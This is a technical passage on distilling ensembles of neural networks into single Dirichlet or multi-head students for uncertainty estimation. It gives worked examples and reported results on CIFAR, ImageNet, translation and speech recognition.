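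For CIFAR-10, the temperature stayed at 10 for 30 epochs, fell steadily to 1 over the next 30, and stayed there for the last 30. Distribution distillation on photographs did not work without annealing from a temperature of at least 5, and starting above 10 brought no clear gain. Mean distillation worked best at a constant temperature of 2.5, and annealing made it less accurate.

Annealing does not work for every ensemble. In *Self-Distribution Distillation*, Fathullah and Gales (2022) could not apply the method to DenseNets, a more modern kind of image network, on CIFAR-100 because the ensemble members were so confident on the training images that distillation became unstable. Very large numbers of classes cause similar problems, which *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets* (2021) addresses.

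### Too little disagreement on the training data

Confident ensemble members also give the student few examples of the disagreement it is supposed to reproduce if the transfer set consists of their training inputs. The members have all fitted the same labels for those inputs, so they disagree less on them than on new ones.

Malinin and colleagues demonstrated the effect on the artificial problem with three spiral arms, using an ensemble of 100 networks as the teacher and 1,000 training points per class. The student's error rate was 12.5%, compared with 12.4% for the ensemble, and near the spirals it correctly separated data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty. Farther out, its knowledge uncertainty was wrongly low in some regions without training data.

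To fill the holes, they sampled points from a thick ring around the spirals, recorded the ensemble's predictions for them, and added both to the transfer set. The student's predictions then became uncertain far from the data, and its error rate hardly changed.

Such auxiliary inputs need no labels, and they don't have to be marked as familiar or unfamiliar, as a Prior Network requires, because the teacher's predictions provide the target. If the ensemble members agree about an auxiliary input, the student learns a sharp Dirichlet for it. The choice of inputs still matters. A ring of points can surround the training data in a problem with two features, while no collection of photographs surrounds CIFAR-10 in the same way.

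### The 2019 results on photographs

For the tests on photographs, Malinin and colleagues trained 100 VGG-16 networks on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Each student had the same architecture as one ensemble member, so it needed a hundredth of the ensemble's forward passes and parameters. The auxiliary images came from CIFAR-100 for the CIFAR-10 student and from CIFAR-10 for the other two.

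The table below shows the CIFAR-100 results. The AUROC columns use knowledge uncertainty for the ensemble and the Dirichlet students, and total uncertainty for the models that give only total uncertainty. All columns except NLL are percentages.

| Model | Error | ECE | NLL | AUROC, LSUN | AUROC, TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 30.4 | 9.3 | 1.16 | 75.6 | 70.5 |
| Ensemble of 100 | 26.3 | 1.2 | 0.88 | 88.4 | 81.7 |
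| Mean distillation | 28.0 | 8.2 | 1.06 | 73.8 | 68.5 |
| Distribution distillation | 27.9 | 4.9 | 1.14 | 83.8 | 77.2 |
| Mean distillation, auxiliary data | 28.2 | 1.9 | 0.98 | 80.6 | 74.2 |
| Distribution distillation, auxiliary data | 28.0 | 5.6 | 1.14 | 86.5 | 80.5 |

Both students recovered a little over half of the ensemble's gain in accuracy. They differed most in OOD detection, where the mean student did worse than an ordinary network and the distribution student came much closer to the ensemble. The distribution student's second uncertainty measure does not explain the whole difference, because when total uncertainty was used for both, the distribution student still scored 80.6% on LSUN against 73.8% for the mean student.

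The calibration results are less favourable to the Dirichlet. The distribution student had the lower ECE without auxiliary data, but adding auxiliary images brought the mean student's ECE to 1.9% and made the distribution student's slightly worse. The mean student also had the better NLL in both cases. On this dataset, mean distillation with some extra unlabelled images would have been the better choice for someone who needed only calibrated probabilities. This was not true of the other two datasets, where auxiliary images did not improve the mean student's calibration and the distribution student had the lower ECE with or without them.

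On CIFAR-10, there was less to gain. The AUROC on LSUN was 91.3% for a single network, 94.4% for the ensemble, 92.2% for the distribution student and 93.8% for the distribution student with auxiliary data. A reverse-KL Prior Network trained on the same auxiliary images had a higher AUROC than all of these, at 95.8%, but its ECE was 12.0%, compared with 2.2% for the student. On TinyImageNet, the student detected CIFAR-100 images with an AUROC of 76.7%, which fell to 75.3% with the auxiliary images. Extra transfer data therefore helps only if the ensemble members disagree on it in the right way.

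Malinin and colleagues also varied the number of models in the teacher ensemble. Distilling from 20 models worked better than distilling from five, but using 50 or 100 gave no conclusive further improvement. They suggest that a more flexible output distribution than a single Dirichlet might make use of the additional models.

### Ensembles that are not Dirichlet-shaped

Histograms of the CIFAR-10 student's uncertainty scores on familiar images were similar to the ensemble's, apart from a longer tail of high scores. On OOD images, the student's uncertainty was consistently higher than the ensemble's. With auxiliary data, the distribution of its knowledge uncertainty was closer to the ensemble's, but still shifted upwards. The mean students' uncertainty on OOD images was usually lower than the ensemble's.

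Malinin and colleagues attribute the excess to the limited range of shapes a Dirichlet can take. The members' predictions bunch together on a familiar image, and a sharp Dirichlet describes them well. On an unfamiliar image, they may form several clusters or a crescent, which no Dirichlet can match. The forward KL divergence makes the student cover every member's prediction, and with them much of the space in between. Toure and Stephens also observe that the predictions of real deep networks rarely follow a Dirichlet.

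For example, suppose four members output (0.5, 0.5) and a fifth outputs (0.999, 0.001). Their average is (0.60, 0.40), and their knowledge uncertainty is 0.12. A Dirichlet with the same mean and variance has a precision of 5.0. Minimizing the distillation loss instead gives approximately Dir(1.18, 0.56), which has a precision of 1.7 and a knowledge uncertainty of 0.20. The fifth member causes almost all of this difference, because the logarithm of 0.001 is −6.9, which dominates the average log-probability of the second class.

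The mean has also moved, from (0.60, 0.40) to (0.68, 0.32), because the loss matches average log-probabilities, not average probabilities. Matching log-probabilities also gives the right mean if the predictions follow a Dirichlet, but otherwise it may not. Calibration depends on the mean, so a shift like this is a plausible reason the CIFAR-100 student's ECE was four times the ensemble's.

OOD detection is affected less because it depends only on how inputs are ranked. If the student exaggerates the spread mostly on unfamiliar inputs, the scores of those inputs move further from the scores of familiar ones, and the AUROC stays the same or rises. With TinyImageNet as the familiar data and LSUN as the OOD data, the student's AUROC was 70.4% and the ensemble's was 69.3%. A threshold chosen for the ensemble would still be wrong for the student.

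The fitted Dirichlet can also understate the ensemble's knowledge uncertainty. If half the members predict (0.9, 0.1) and half predict (0.1, 0.9), the ensemble's knowledge uncertainty is 0.37, but the best-fitting Dirichlet's is only 0.26, because it has to put some of its probability between the two clusters.

One can measure the mismatch without training a student. *Ensemble-Based Dirichlet Modeling for Predictive Uncertainty and Selective Classification* (2026) fits a Dirichlet for each input by matching the means and variances of the ensemble's class probabilities. The whole ensemble still has to run, but comparing the fitted Dirichlet with the ensemble's raw predictions shows how much information the Dirichlet form loses, apart from any errors a student would add.

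### Teachers sampled from a posterior

A Bayesian teacher can have far more members than anyone could store. Bayesian Dark Knowledge, a mean distillation method from 2015, gets around this by training the student while the sampler is running. The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, takes a gradient step on a small batch of data and adds random noise to the weights:

θ ← θ + (η/2) [∇ ln p(θ) + (N/B) Σ ∇ ln p(y_i | x_i, θ)] + noise with variance η

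Here η is the step size, N is the training set size and B is the batch size. The noise keeps the weights moving through the posterior instead of settling at one solution. At intervals, the student takes a training step towards the current network's predictions, and the sampler then overwrites that network's weights.

Vadera, Jalain and Marlin (2020), in *Generalized Bayesian Posterior Expectation Distillation for Deep Neural Networks*, used this procedure with about 100,000 sampled networks. They trained one student with the Dirichlet loss, which works here because it is an average over members and the student can therefore process them one at a time. Their own alternative skips the Dirichlet and directly learns the average prediction and the average entropy, from which knowledge uncertainty follows by subtraction. With knowledge uncertainty as the score, the AUROC values for OOD detection,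 in per cent, were:

| Network and familiar data | OOD data | Teacher | Dirichlet student | Direct student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | Japanese characters | 97.6 | 89.9 | 92.8 |
| Fully connected, digits | Letters in varied fonts | 99.0 | 68.1 | 76.2 |
| Convolutional, digits | Japanese characters | 95.6 | 95.2 | 93.2 |
| Convolutional, digits | Letters in varied fonts | 94.6 | 93.9 | 93.4 |
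| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 79.6 | 79.2 | 80.8 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 75.2 | 71.3 | 76.7 |

The shape of the Dirichlet cannot be the main cause of the serious drop from 99.0% to 68.1%, since the direct student fell almost as far. The convolutional students kept nearly all of the teacher's performance on the same letters. Vadera and colleagues found the direct student better at OOD detection in 75% of cases across all their settings. The direct student also reproduced the teacher's data uncertainty on CIFAR-10 more accurately, with an average error of 0.146, compared with 0.328 for the Dirichlet student.

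The students in the table were the largest of those tested. They need far fewer forward passes than 100,000 networks, but the result gives little evidence of how small a student can be.

### Bootstrap teachers and the 2024 benchmark

Shen and colleagues proposed a teacher ensemble that includes some of the variation from collecting different data. They trained 100 networks, each on a random 80% of the training images. They found that the knowledge uncertainty of a student distilled from this ensemble can fall as the dataset grows.

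The subsets should also make the members disagree more on training data, where they otherwise disagree too little. On average, 20 of the 100 members were not trained on a given training image, so their predictions for it resemble predictions for a new image.

Their benchmark compared the bootstrap student with a student of an ordinary 100-member ensemble, a student of a dropout network sampled 100 times, and several Dirichlet networks trained directly from labels. All the methods used the same base architectures. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and mutual information as the score, the AUROC values in per cent were:

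| Method | House numbers | Clothing | TinyImageNet | Corrupted CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior Network, reverse KL | 72.6 | 79.8 | 74.0 | 77.6 |
| Evidential network | 96.2 | 90.3 | 86.3 | 98.7 |
| Belief matching | 97.5 | 93.6 | 87.4 | 98.8 |
| Posterior Network | 94.4 | 89.8 | 86.3 | 96.8 |
| Student of a dropout network | 89.1 | 87.9 | 83.9 | 90.3 |
| Student of an ordinary ensemble | 95.8 | 92.7 | 89.0 | 95.7 |
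| Student of a bootstrap ensemble | 97.2 | 94.4 | 89.6 | 98.2 |

Distillation has no clear advantage here. Belief matching, which trains only one network, beats the ordinary ensemble's student on three of the four sets and the bootstrap student on two.

The case for distillation is stronger on CIFAR-100. The ordinary ensemble's student averaged 75.7% over the same kinds of OOD data, while the best direct methods, belief matching and the Prior Network, both averaged 70.6%. Scoring with differential entropy raised the student's average to 80.9% but did not help the best direct methods. Shen and colleagues report that the bootstrap student also did better than the direct methods. But distillation alone was not enough, since the dropout network's student averaged only 58.8% and scored 31.6% on corrupted images, far below chance.

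The second task was to separate a model's errors from its correct answers, using the highest class probability. The table includes Fisher-EDL, a variant of the evidential network whose loss accounts for the Fisher information of the Dirichlet. All values are percentages.

| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 AUROC for errors | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
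| Prior Network, reverse KL | 85.4 | 86.6 | 57.9 | 81.8 |
| Evidential network | 89.9 | 89.7 | 62.9 | 84.9 |
| Fisher-EDL | 88.2 | 90.4 | 55.9 | 86.1 |
| Belief matching | 88.7 | 90.0 | 54.3 | 82.6 |
| Student of a dropout network | 89.1 | 89.3 | 61.0 | 84.4 |
| Student of an ordinary ensemble | 89.4 | 89.6 | 65.0 | 85.3 |
| Student of a bootstrap ensemble | 89.4 | 90.2 | 65.4 | 85.7 |

Fisher-EDL has the highest AUROC on both datasets for this task, although Shen and colleagues describe the distilled methods as clearly better here too. The students' advantage on CIFAR-100 is accuracy. The bootstrap student classified 65.4% of the images correctly and Fisher-EDL 55.9%, so a system using the student would have fewer errors to catch.

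Training on subsets did not make the student less accurate, although Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that resampling the data harmed their ensembles. The benchmark does not include the teachers, so it does not show how much the students lost in distillation. It also lacks a mean student, which would have shown how much of the improvement comes from imitating an ensemble and how much from the Dirichlet.

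### The full cost

A distilled student takes little compute to run, but producing it takes a lot because the ensemble has to be trained first. In the 2019 experiments on CIFAR-10, each member trained for 45 epochs and the student for 90. With 100 members, the total is 4,590 epochs, or 102 times the training of a single network. With 20 members, it would be 990 epochs, or 22 times. Adding auxiliary data of the same size as the training set doubles the compute needed to train the student.

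Storing the teacher's predictions for 50,000 images, 100 members and 100 classes takes 500 million numbers, or 2 gigabytes at 32-bit precision. At a fixed temperature, one could store only the average log-probabilities, which take up a hundredth of the space. But annealing the temperature changes those averages, so it requires every member's logits.

Whether distillation is worthwhile depends on the alternative. Someone who would otherwise deploy the ensemble has to train its members anyway, so only distilling the student adds computation. If processing an image in training takes about as much computation as three forward passes, training the CIFAR-10 student and recording the predictions of 20 members takes the equivalent of about 14.5 million passes. The student then saves 19 passes on each prediction, so it makes up for the added computation after roughly 760,000 predictions. A directly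 trained Dirichlet network also needs only one pass per prediction, so compared with that alternative, distillation never recovers the computation used for the teacher and has to be justified by better predictions or better uncertainty estimates.

A smaller teacher ensemble takes less compute, but its student may be worse at OOD detection. The bootstrap student's OOD detection improved as its teacher grew from 5 members to 100, especially on CIFAR-100, whereas Malinin and colleagues had found that the gains levelled off at about 20 members.

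In self-distribution distillation, Fathullah and Gales use a single network as both teacher and student. During training, they multiply the features entering the last layer by random noise, and several noisy passes through that layer give several predictions. The network learns the labels through these predictions, while its noise-free output is trained to match a Dirichlet fitted to these predictions. The only additional computation is the repeated pass through the last layer.

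In their 2022 test on CIFAR-100, this raised the accuracy of a DenseNet with 0.8 million parameters from 74.6% to 75.7% and cut its ECE from 12.0% to 2.5%. An ensemble of five ordinary DenseNets was more accurate, at 79.3%, and had a lower ECE, at 1.4%, but it had five times the parameters and took 11.5 milliseconds per image instead of 2.3. On LSUN, the single network's AUROC with knowledge uncertainty was 80.0%, about the same as the ensemble's 79.2%. With total uncertainty, the ensemble did better, at 82.9% against 80.7%.

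With more compute, the two approaches can be combined. Fathullah and Gales trained five of these networks and distilled them into one Dirichlet student. This worked, although distilling ordinary DenseNets had failed. Using knowledge uncertainty, the student reached an AUROC of 86.4% on LSUN, higher than either ensemble.

In the low-compute version, the designer chooses the strength of the noise and so determines much of the disagreement that the student learns. Directly trained networks have a similar drawback. Low knowledge uncertainty from such a student shows that the prediction withstands that noise, which is weaker evidence than agreement between networks trained separately on different samples of the data.

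## Distillation with thousands of classes

The distribution distillation experiments described so far had at most 200 classes. ImageNet has 1,000, and a translation model picks each word or word fragment from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. In *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales report that training with the original likelihood loss does not begin to converge on tasks of this size. They trace the failure to the loss's gradient and propose a different loss.

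### Why the near-zero classes dominate

Each training step changes the student's logits in proportion to the gradient of the loss. In mean distillation with cross-entropy, the gradient for the logit of class c is

m_c − π̂_c

where m_c is the student's probability for the class and π̂_c is the ensemble's average probability. If both are close to zero, so is the gradient. For the Dirichlet likelihood, the gradient is

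α_c [ψ(α_c) − ψ(α₀) − ℓ_c]

where ℓ_c is again the average log-probability that the members give to class c. The logarithm falls without limit as a probability approaches zero, so a class that every member considers almost impossible can still produce a large gradient.

Suppose an ensemble gives the right class a probability of 0.9999 and divides the remaining 0.0001 equally among 999 other classes. The table applies the two formulas to three stages of training that Ryabinin and colleagues analyse. At the start, the student outputs a flat Dirichlet. Near the end, it has a precision of 90,000 and gives the other classes a total probability of 0.0005. After a confident mistake, it has the same precision but swaps the probabilities of the right class and a wrong one. The entries are absolute values, summed over all 999 classes in the columns for the other classes.

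| Stage | Cross-entropy, right class | Cross-entropy, all others | Dirichlet likelihood, right class | Dirichlet likelihood, all others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.999 | 0.999 | 7.5 | 8,600 |
| Near the end | 0.0004 | 0.0004 | 36 | 810 |
| Confident mistake | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1,450,000 |

With cross-entropy, the gradient of the right class always balances the combined gradient of all the others. Under the Dirichlet likelihood, each of the 999 near-zero classes starts with a gradient of 8.6, larger than that of the right class. Their total is about 1,150 times the right class's gradient, compared with 27 times for ten classes. Training therefore concentrates on matching probabilities of about one in ten million, which hardly affect the prediction, and fits the plausible classes only after the rest.

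Without temperature annealing, the likelihood loss gave a 4.9% error rate on an artificial ten-class problem with spiral arms, while the new loss gave 0.6%. With 20 classes, the likelihood loss failed to converge.

Many classes make the problem worse, but very confident teachers can cause it with only a few classes. In *Logit-Based Ensemble Distribution Distillation for Robust Autoregressive Sequence Uncertainties*, Fathullah, Xia and Gales (2023) distilled ten small networks on a problem with three overlapping classes. The gradients from regions where the networks were confident grew so large that training diverged, and the researchers had to stop it early.

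### Summarising the ensemble as one Dirichlet

The remedy has two parts. The first is to replace the members' separate predictions for each input with a single Dirichlet, the proxy, which becomes the student's target. Its mean is the ensemble's average prediction π̂. Its precision comes from an approximation that Thomas Minka published in 2000:

β₀ = (K − 1) / (2 Σ π̂_c (ln π̂_c − ℓ_c))

The sum in the denominator measures disagreement among the ensemble's members. It is the average KL divergence from the ensemble's mean to each member, known as reverse mutual information. Ordinary mutual information instead averages the divergences from each member to the mean. If the members agree exactly, the sum is zero and the precision is infinite.

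Take three classes and two members, which predict (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). The mean is (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the terms of the sum are:

| Class | π̂_c | ln π̂_c | ℓ_c | π̂_c (ln π̂_c − ℓ_c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | −0.357 | −0.367 | 0.0072 |
| 2 | 0.2 | −1.609 | −1.753 | 0.0288 |
| 3 | 0.1 | −2.303 | −2.303 | 0 |

They add up to 0.036, so the precision is 2/(2 × 0.036), or about 27.8. Multiplying the mean by this precision gives Dir(19.5, 5.6, 2.8). The mutual information of this Dirichlet is about 0.034, close to the ensemble's 0.033. Adding one to every parameter gives the target, Dir(20.5, 6.6, 3.8).

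Unlike a likelihood fit, this calculation cannot shift the mean, but the precision is still sensitive to outliers because it depends on average log-probabilities. In the earlier example of four members at (0.5, 0.5) and a fifth at (0.999, 0.001), the calculation keeps the mean at (0.60, 0.40) but gives a precision of only 1.2, compared with 5.0 from matching the variance.

### Reversing the divergence and adding one

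The second part of the remedy is to minimise the reverse KL divergence, from the student's Dirichlet to the proxy. Malinin and Gales had used the same direction for Prior Networks to avoid targets with several peaks. Here there is only one target per input, and the reason is the gradient:

α_c [(α_c − β_c) ψ′(α_c) − (α₀ − β₀) ψ′(α₀)]

where β_c = β₀π̂_c and ψ′ is the derivative of the digamma function. The teacher's near-zero probabilities now enter directly instead of through their logarithms. At the start of training, with a proxy precision of 100,000, the gradient for the right class is about 164,000 and the total for the other 999 is about 101,000. The forward divergence has the same fault as the likelihood, so using a proxy without changing the direction would not help.

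Near the end of training, however, the near-zero classes again have the larger total gradient, 784 against 40 for the right class. By then their parameters are about 0.045, where ψ′ is very large (494, compared with 1.5 at 1.045). Ryabinin and colleagues therefore add one to every parameter of both the student and the proxy. With the same logits, the right class then has a gradient of 150 and all the others together have 7.

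Dividing the divergence by β₀ and dropping a constant gives the final loss:

L = E[−Σ π̂_c ln π_c] + KL(Dir(α) ‖ Dir(1, …, 1)) / β₀

The expectation is over the student's Dirichlet. The first term is an upper bound on the cross-entropy used in mean distillation, and dividing by β₀ keeps the loss on a similar scale, so the same training settings work for both. The loss has the same form as belief matching, but the ensemble's average prediction replaces the label and 1/β₀ replaces the penalty weight λ. The weight for each input therefore depends on the ensemble's disagreement and doesn't have to be chosen by hand.

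Adding one makes every Dirichlet parameter at least one, which keeps the mutual information below 0.43 however many classes there are. A ten-member ensemble can reach log 10, or about 2.3. The student can still rank inputs in the right order, but its values are on a different scale. The added ones also pull the mean of the Dirichlet towards equal probabilities, as in evidential networks. The softmax of the student's logits leaves the ones out, so it can still match the ensemble's average.

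### Ten networks on ImageNet

Ryabinin and colleagues trained ten ResNet-50 networks, a standard image architecture, on ImageNet and distilled them into one network of the same size. This cuts forward passes and parameters by a factor of ten. They tested on the ordinary validation images, on ImageNet-C, which adds noise, blur and other corruptions, and on ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of ImageNet's classes. All values are percentages.

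| Model | Validation accuracy | Validation ECE | ImageNet-C accuracy | ImageNet-C ECE | ImageNet-R accuracy | ImageNet-R ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 75.9 | 4.8 | 39.1 | 11.3 | 35.0 | 21.3 |
| Mean distillation | 77.0 | 1.6 | 40.6 | 5.8 | 37.0 | 15.8 |
| Distribution distillation | 77.1 | 1.6 | 40.6 | 4.7 | 36.9 | 12.1 |
| Ensemble of ten | 79.0 | 2.3 | 43.5 | 4.5 | 38.8 | 9.8 |

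The two students are equally accurate, and on validation images each recovers a little over a third of the ensemble's gain in accuracy. On those images they are also equally well calibrated, and better calibrated than the ensemble. On ImageNet-R, however, the mean student closes about half of the gap in ECE between a single network and the ensemble, while the distribution student closes about four fifths. An earlier version of the paper gave slightly different values for the two students, 16.1% and 11.8%.

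Even the better-calibrated models were poorly calibrated on ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are especially hard for classifiers. Every model got about 4% of them right, and the ECE was 51.1% for the single network, 42.9% for the distribution student and 42.0% for the ensemble.

The OOD results are less favourable. ImageNet-A, C and R show familiar classes in unfamiliar ways, while ImageNet-O contains only classes that are not in ImageNet. The AUROC values, in per cent, were:

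| Model and measure | ImageNet-O | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network, total uncertainty | 50.7 | 85.8 | 79.9 | 83.0 |
| Mean student, total uncertainty | 48.8 | 87.2 | 80.8 | 83.9 |
| Distribution student, total uncertainty | 52.1 | 86.8 | 80.2 | 83.7 |
| Distribution student, knowledge uncertainty | 53.2 | 84.7 | 77.4 | 81.9 |
| Ensemble, total uncertainty | 54.6 | 88.8 | 82.0 | 86.1 |
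| Ensemble, knowledge uncertainty | 61.2 | 87.2 | 78.1 | 84.4 |

On the three sets with familiar classes, total uncertainty worked better than knowledge uncertainty, and the mean student did slightly better than the distribution student, so learning the spread did not help detect these images. Knowledge uncertainty was clearly better only for the ensemble on ImageNet-O, and the distribution student lost most of that advantage.

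The drop in score on ImageNet-O could come from the Dirichlet summary or from the student. The earlier version separated the two by calculating the proxy directly from the ensemble's predictions on the test images, without a student. With reverse mutual information, the ensemble scored 62.7%, the proxy 62.9% and the student 53.2%. The summary therefore kept the signal, but the student did not reproduce it.

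This comparison favours the proxy, because the formula sets its precision from the ensemble's reverse mutual information, so the two should rank images almost identically under that measure. With ordinary mutual information, the ensemble scored 61.2%, the proxy 56.2% and the student 53.2%, so five of the eight points were lost in summarising the ensemble as the proxy. In the first comparison, though, the proxy's precision separated the new classes as well as the ensemble did, so a student that had learned to predict it for unfamiliar images would have scored about 63%. The student learned only from ImageNet's training images, none of which came from a new class.

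### Later tests on smaller image sets

Two later groups used the proxy loss as a baseline for their own methods, on at most 200 classes. *Fast Ensembling with Diffusion Schrödinger Bridge* (2024) distilled ensembles of three ResNets into students the size of one member. The results, in per cent, were:

| Model | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 ECE | TinyImageNet accuracy | TinyImageNet ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
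| Single network | 72.3 | 15.3 | 59.3 | 20.2 |
| Mean distillation | 74.2 | 18.2 | 60.8 | 21.3 |
| Distribution distillation with a proxy | 73.4 | 19.7 | 60.7 | 22.8 |
| Ensemble of three | 76.0 | 12.3 | 63.8 | 18.4 |

Both students were more accurate than a single network but worse calibrated, and the distribution student had the highest ECE on both datasets. This is the opposite of the ImageNet result.

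Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a different problem, low accuracy, in *Knowledge Distillation of Uncertainty using Deep Latent Factor Model*. Their proxy student had the lowest ECE of six distillation methods on CIFAR-100, at 7.4%, but its accuracy was only 67.6%, compared with 81.4% for the teachers. Four of the other five methods had accuracies between 77% and 80%. Park and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to unstable learning of the Dirichlet parameters.

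The transfer set may explain part of the conflicting calibration results. Ensemble members disagree little on images they have fitted, and networks can fit the small CIFAR-100 training set almost perfectly. A ResNet-50 still makes many mistakes on its ImageNet training images, which leaves more disagreement for the distilled model to learn from. None of these experiments tests this explanation, and the ImageNet result does not show that the proxy loss improves calibration in general.

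### Models that write a sequence

A translation model writes its output one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each step is a classification in which the model chooses the next token based on the source text and the tokens it has already written. A Dirichlet student outputs a separate Dirichlet at each step, and averaging the uncertainty over the steps gives a score for the sentence.

The first attempts came before the proxy loss. Fathullah, Gales and Malinin (2020), in *Ensemble Distillation Approaches for Grammatical Error Correction*, distilled five transformers that corrected the English of language learners. They lowered the temperature from 10 to 3 and stopped there because training became unstable below that. On GLEU, a measure of correction quality (higher is better), single models averaged 69.5, the ensemble scored 70.6 and a mean student scored 69.9. The student trained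 with the Dirichlet likelihood scored 68.0. Fitting a Dirichlet to the ensemble's predictions and then minimising the forward KL divergence to it raised this to 68.8, still below the single-model average.

The difficulty arose partly because students train on correct preceding words but in use must continue from words they generated themselves. The distribution student's uncertainty tracked the ensemble's well when the preceding words were correct, and less well when the student had generated them. Fathullah and colleagues therefore used the mean student to generate the corrected sentence and the distribution student to estimate the uncertainty from that sentence. This needs two models instead of five, so it saves less than a single student would.

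The pair's uncertainty was useful for choosing which sentences people should correct, but only slightly more so than sentence length. When people corrected the 10% of sentences with the highest knowledge uncertainty, GLEU rose to 80.5 for the pair and 81.0 for the ensemble. When they corrected the longest sentences instead, the pair reached 80.1.

*Ensemble Distillation for Structured Prediction* (2020) aimed at calibration, which depends on both kinds of uncertainty together, so it avoided the problem by training students only on the ensemble's mean.

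With the proxy loss, a single student was enough. Ryabinin and colleagues distilled ten large transformers trained on the WMT17 English–German data, with a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens. On BLEU, a standard measure of translation quality, a single model scored 28.8, the mean student 29.4, the distribution student 29.5 and the ensemble 30.1. The OOD inputs were English sentences with their tokens shuffled, transcripts of English speech, and German and French sentences given to the model, which expects English. Knowledge uncertainty here is measured by reverse mutual information, and the AUROC values are in per cent.

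| Model and measure | Shuffled | Speech | German | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, total uncertainty | 80.7 | 73.7 | 32.8 | 27.1 |
| Mean student, total uncertainty | 79.5 | 75.9 | 35.4 | 15.6 |
| Distribution student, total uncertainty | 78.3 | 77.0 | 38.3 | 15.9 |
| Distribution student, knowledge uncertainty | 97.1 | 78.5 | 70.9 | 60.1 |
| Ensemble, total uncertainty | 83.7 | 67.8 | 39.5 | 25.0 |
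| Ensemble, knowledge uncertainty | 97.4 | 73.7 | 82.4 | 73.6 |

The spread matters far more here than it did on ImageNet. Measured by total uncertainty, every model was usually more certain about French or German input than about English, possibly because it copied the foreign words and was rarely uncertain about the next one. Knowledge uncertainty, which a mean student cannot provide, raised the scores above chance. The distribution student matched the ensemble on shuffled text and beat it on speech transcripts, but scored 11.5 points below it on German and 13.5 points below it on French.

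Distillation worked less well for speech recognition. Ryabinin and colleagues distilled an ensemble of six models with a vocabulary of 5,000 tokens. The student got 7.1% of words wrong, compared with 6.1% for a single model and 4.2% for the ensemble. On recordings of meetings, its knowledge uncertainty had an AUROC of 76.8%, far below the ensemble's 94.9%. They suspect the student needed longer training. The student's NLL of 0.25 was still better than a single model's 0.35.

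Fathullah, Xia and Gales repeated the translation experiment in 2023 with a cheaper teacher, a snapshot ensemble. This consists of copies of one model saved at intervals during a single training run, in which the learning rate repeatedly rises and falls. On English–German, training the teacher and the Dirichlet student together took twice the time of a single model, whereas an ensemble of five separately trained models took five times as long before any distillation. The AUROC values with knowledge uncertainty, in per cent, were:

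| Task and model | Medical text | Reddit comments | Wikipedia articles on Kyoto |
|---|---|---|---|
| English–German, snapshot ensemble | 62.6 | 63.1 | 47.4 |
| English–German, Dirichlet student | 57.1 | 65.6 | 36.2 |
| English–Russian, snapshot ensemble | 55.0 | 69.3 | 60.9 |
| English–Russian, Dirichlet student | 52.9 | 69.4 | 60.0 |

The English–Russian student, which was larger than the English–German student and trained on 58 million sentence pairs instead of 4.5 million, scored within about two points of its teacher. The English–German student scored more than eleven points below its teacher on the Kyoto articles, where even the teacher scored below chance.

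Sentence length probably explains some of these low scores. An ensemble of five separately trained models was less uncertain when its output was longer, so an OOD set with long sentences could get lower uncertainty than the ordinary test set. For a student that predicted a distribution over logits instead of a Dirichlet, total uncertainty was almost unrelated to length. On the English–German task, this student detected the medical text with an AUROC of 73.1%, higher than either kind of ensemble.

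## Students that do not output a single Dirichlet

Some members of an ensemble can favour one class while others favour another, and a single Dirichlet cannot represent such a split. Several research groups have therefore designed students with other outputs, such as a separate prediction for each member, predictions generated from random noise, or a range of probabilities for each class. Some of these students have fewer parameters than the ensemble but need almost as many forward passes, and a more flexible output has not always given better uncertainty estimates.

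### Two camps and one Dirichlet

In the earlier example, half the ensemble's members output (0.9, 0.1) and the other half output (0.1, 0.9). A two-class Dirichlet with equal parameters has a single peak at (0.5, 0.5), a flat density, or a density that rises toward the corners, so it cannot have peaks at 0.1 and 0.9. Minimizing the distillation loss gives Dir(0.65, 0.65), which puts about 48% of its probability on vectors that give the first class between 0.2 and 0.8, where no member's prediction lies. Its knowledge uncertainty is 0.26, compared with 0.37 for the ensemble. Matching the members' variance instead gives Dir(0.28, 0.28), which overstates the knowledge uncertainty at 0.41.

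Penso, Achituve and Fetaya (2022), in *Functional Ensemble Distillation*, measured this loss on photographs. They sampled 120 networks from an approximate posterior and fitted a Dirichlet to their predictions for each test image. On CIFAR-100, two different networks predicted the same class 72.0% of the time, while two samples from an image's fitted Dirichlet did so 77.1% of the time.

A trained Dirichlet student had an agreement of 100%. The Dirichlet form therefore accounts for only about 5 of the 28 points, and training accounts for the rest. This student may have trained unusually badly, since it had too little spread, while the 2019 students had too much on unfamiliar images. But a more flexible output alone would not have fixed it.

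### A head for each member

The most direct alternative keeps the members' predictions separate. Tran, Veeling and colleagues (2020), in *Hydra*, give the student one shared body, which computes features, and M heads, which each turn those features into a probability vector. Each head imitates one member:

L = (1/M) Σ_m KL(prediction of member m ‖ prediction of head m)

Half the heads can then output (0.9, 0.1) and half (0.1, 0.9), and the usual ensemble formulas give the right knowledge uncertainty. Training starts with one head, which learns the ensemble's average prediction. The researchers then copy this head M − 1 times and train each copy to match a different ensemble member. Without the single-head phase, training sometimes failed to converge.

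Tran and colleagues distilled ensembles of 50 networks and measured the average gap between the student's knowledge uncertainty and the ensemble's. On rotated digits, the gap was 0.05 for Hydra and 0.29 for a Dirichlet student. On six other sets of shifted or unfamiliar images and ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the differences between the two students' gaps were mostly within the variation between runs, and the Dirichlet student was closer to the ensemble on four. For ordinary digits, the published values for the Dirichlet student contradict each other. Its average knowledge uncertainty is 0.116 above the ensemble's in one place, but its average gap is 0.00003 in another.

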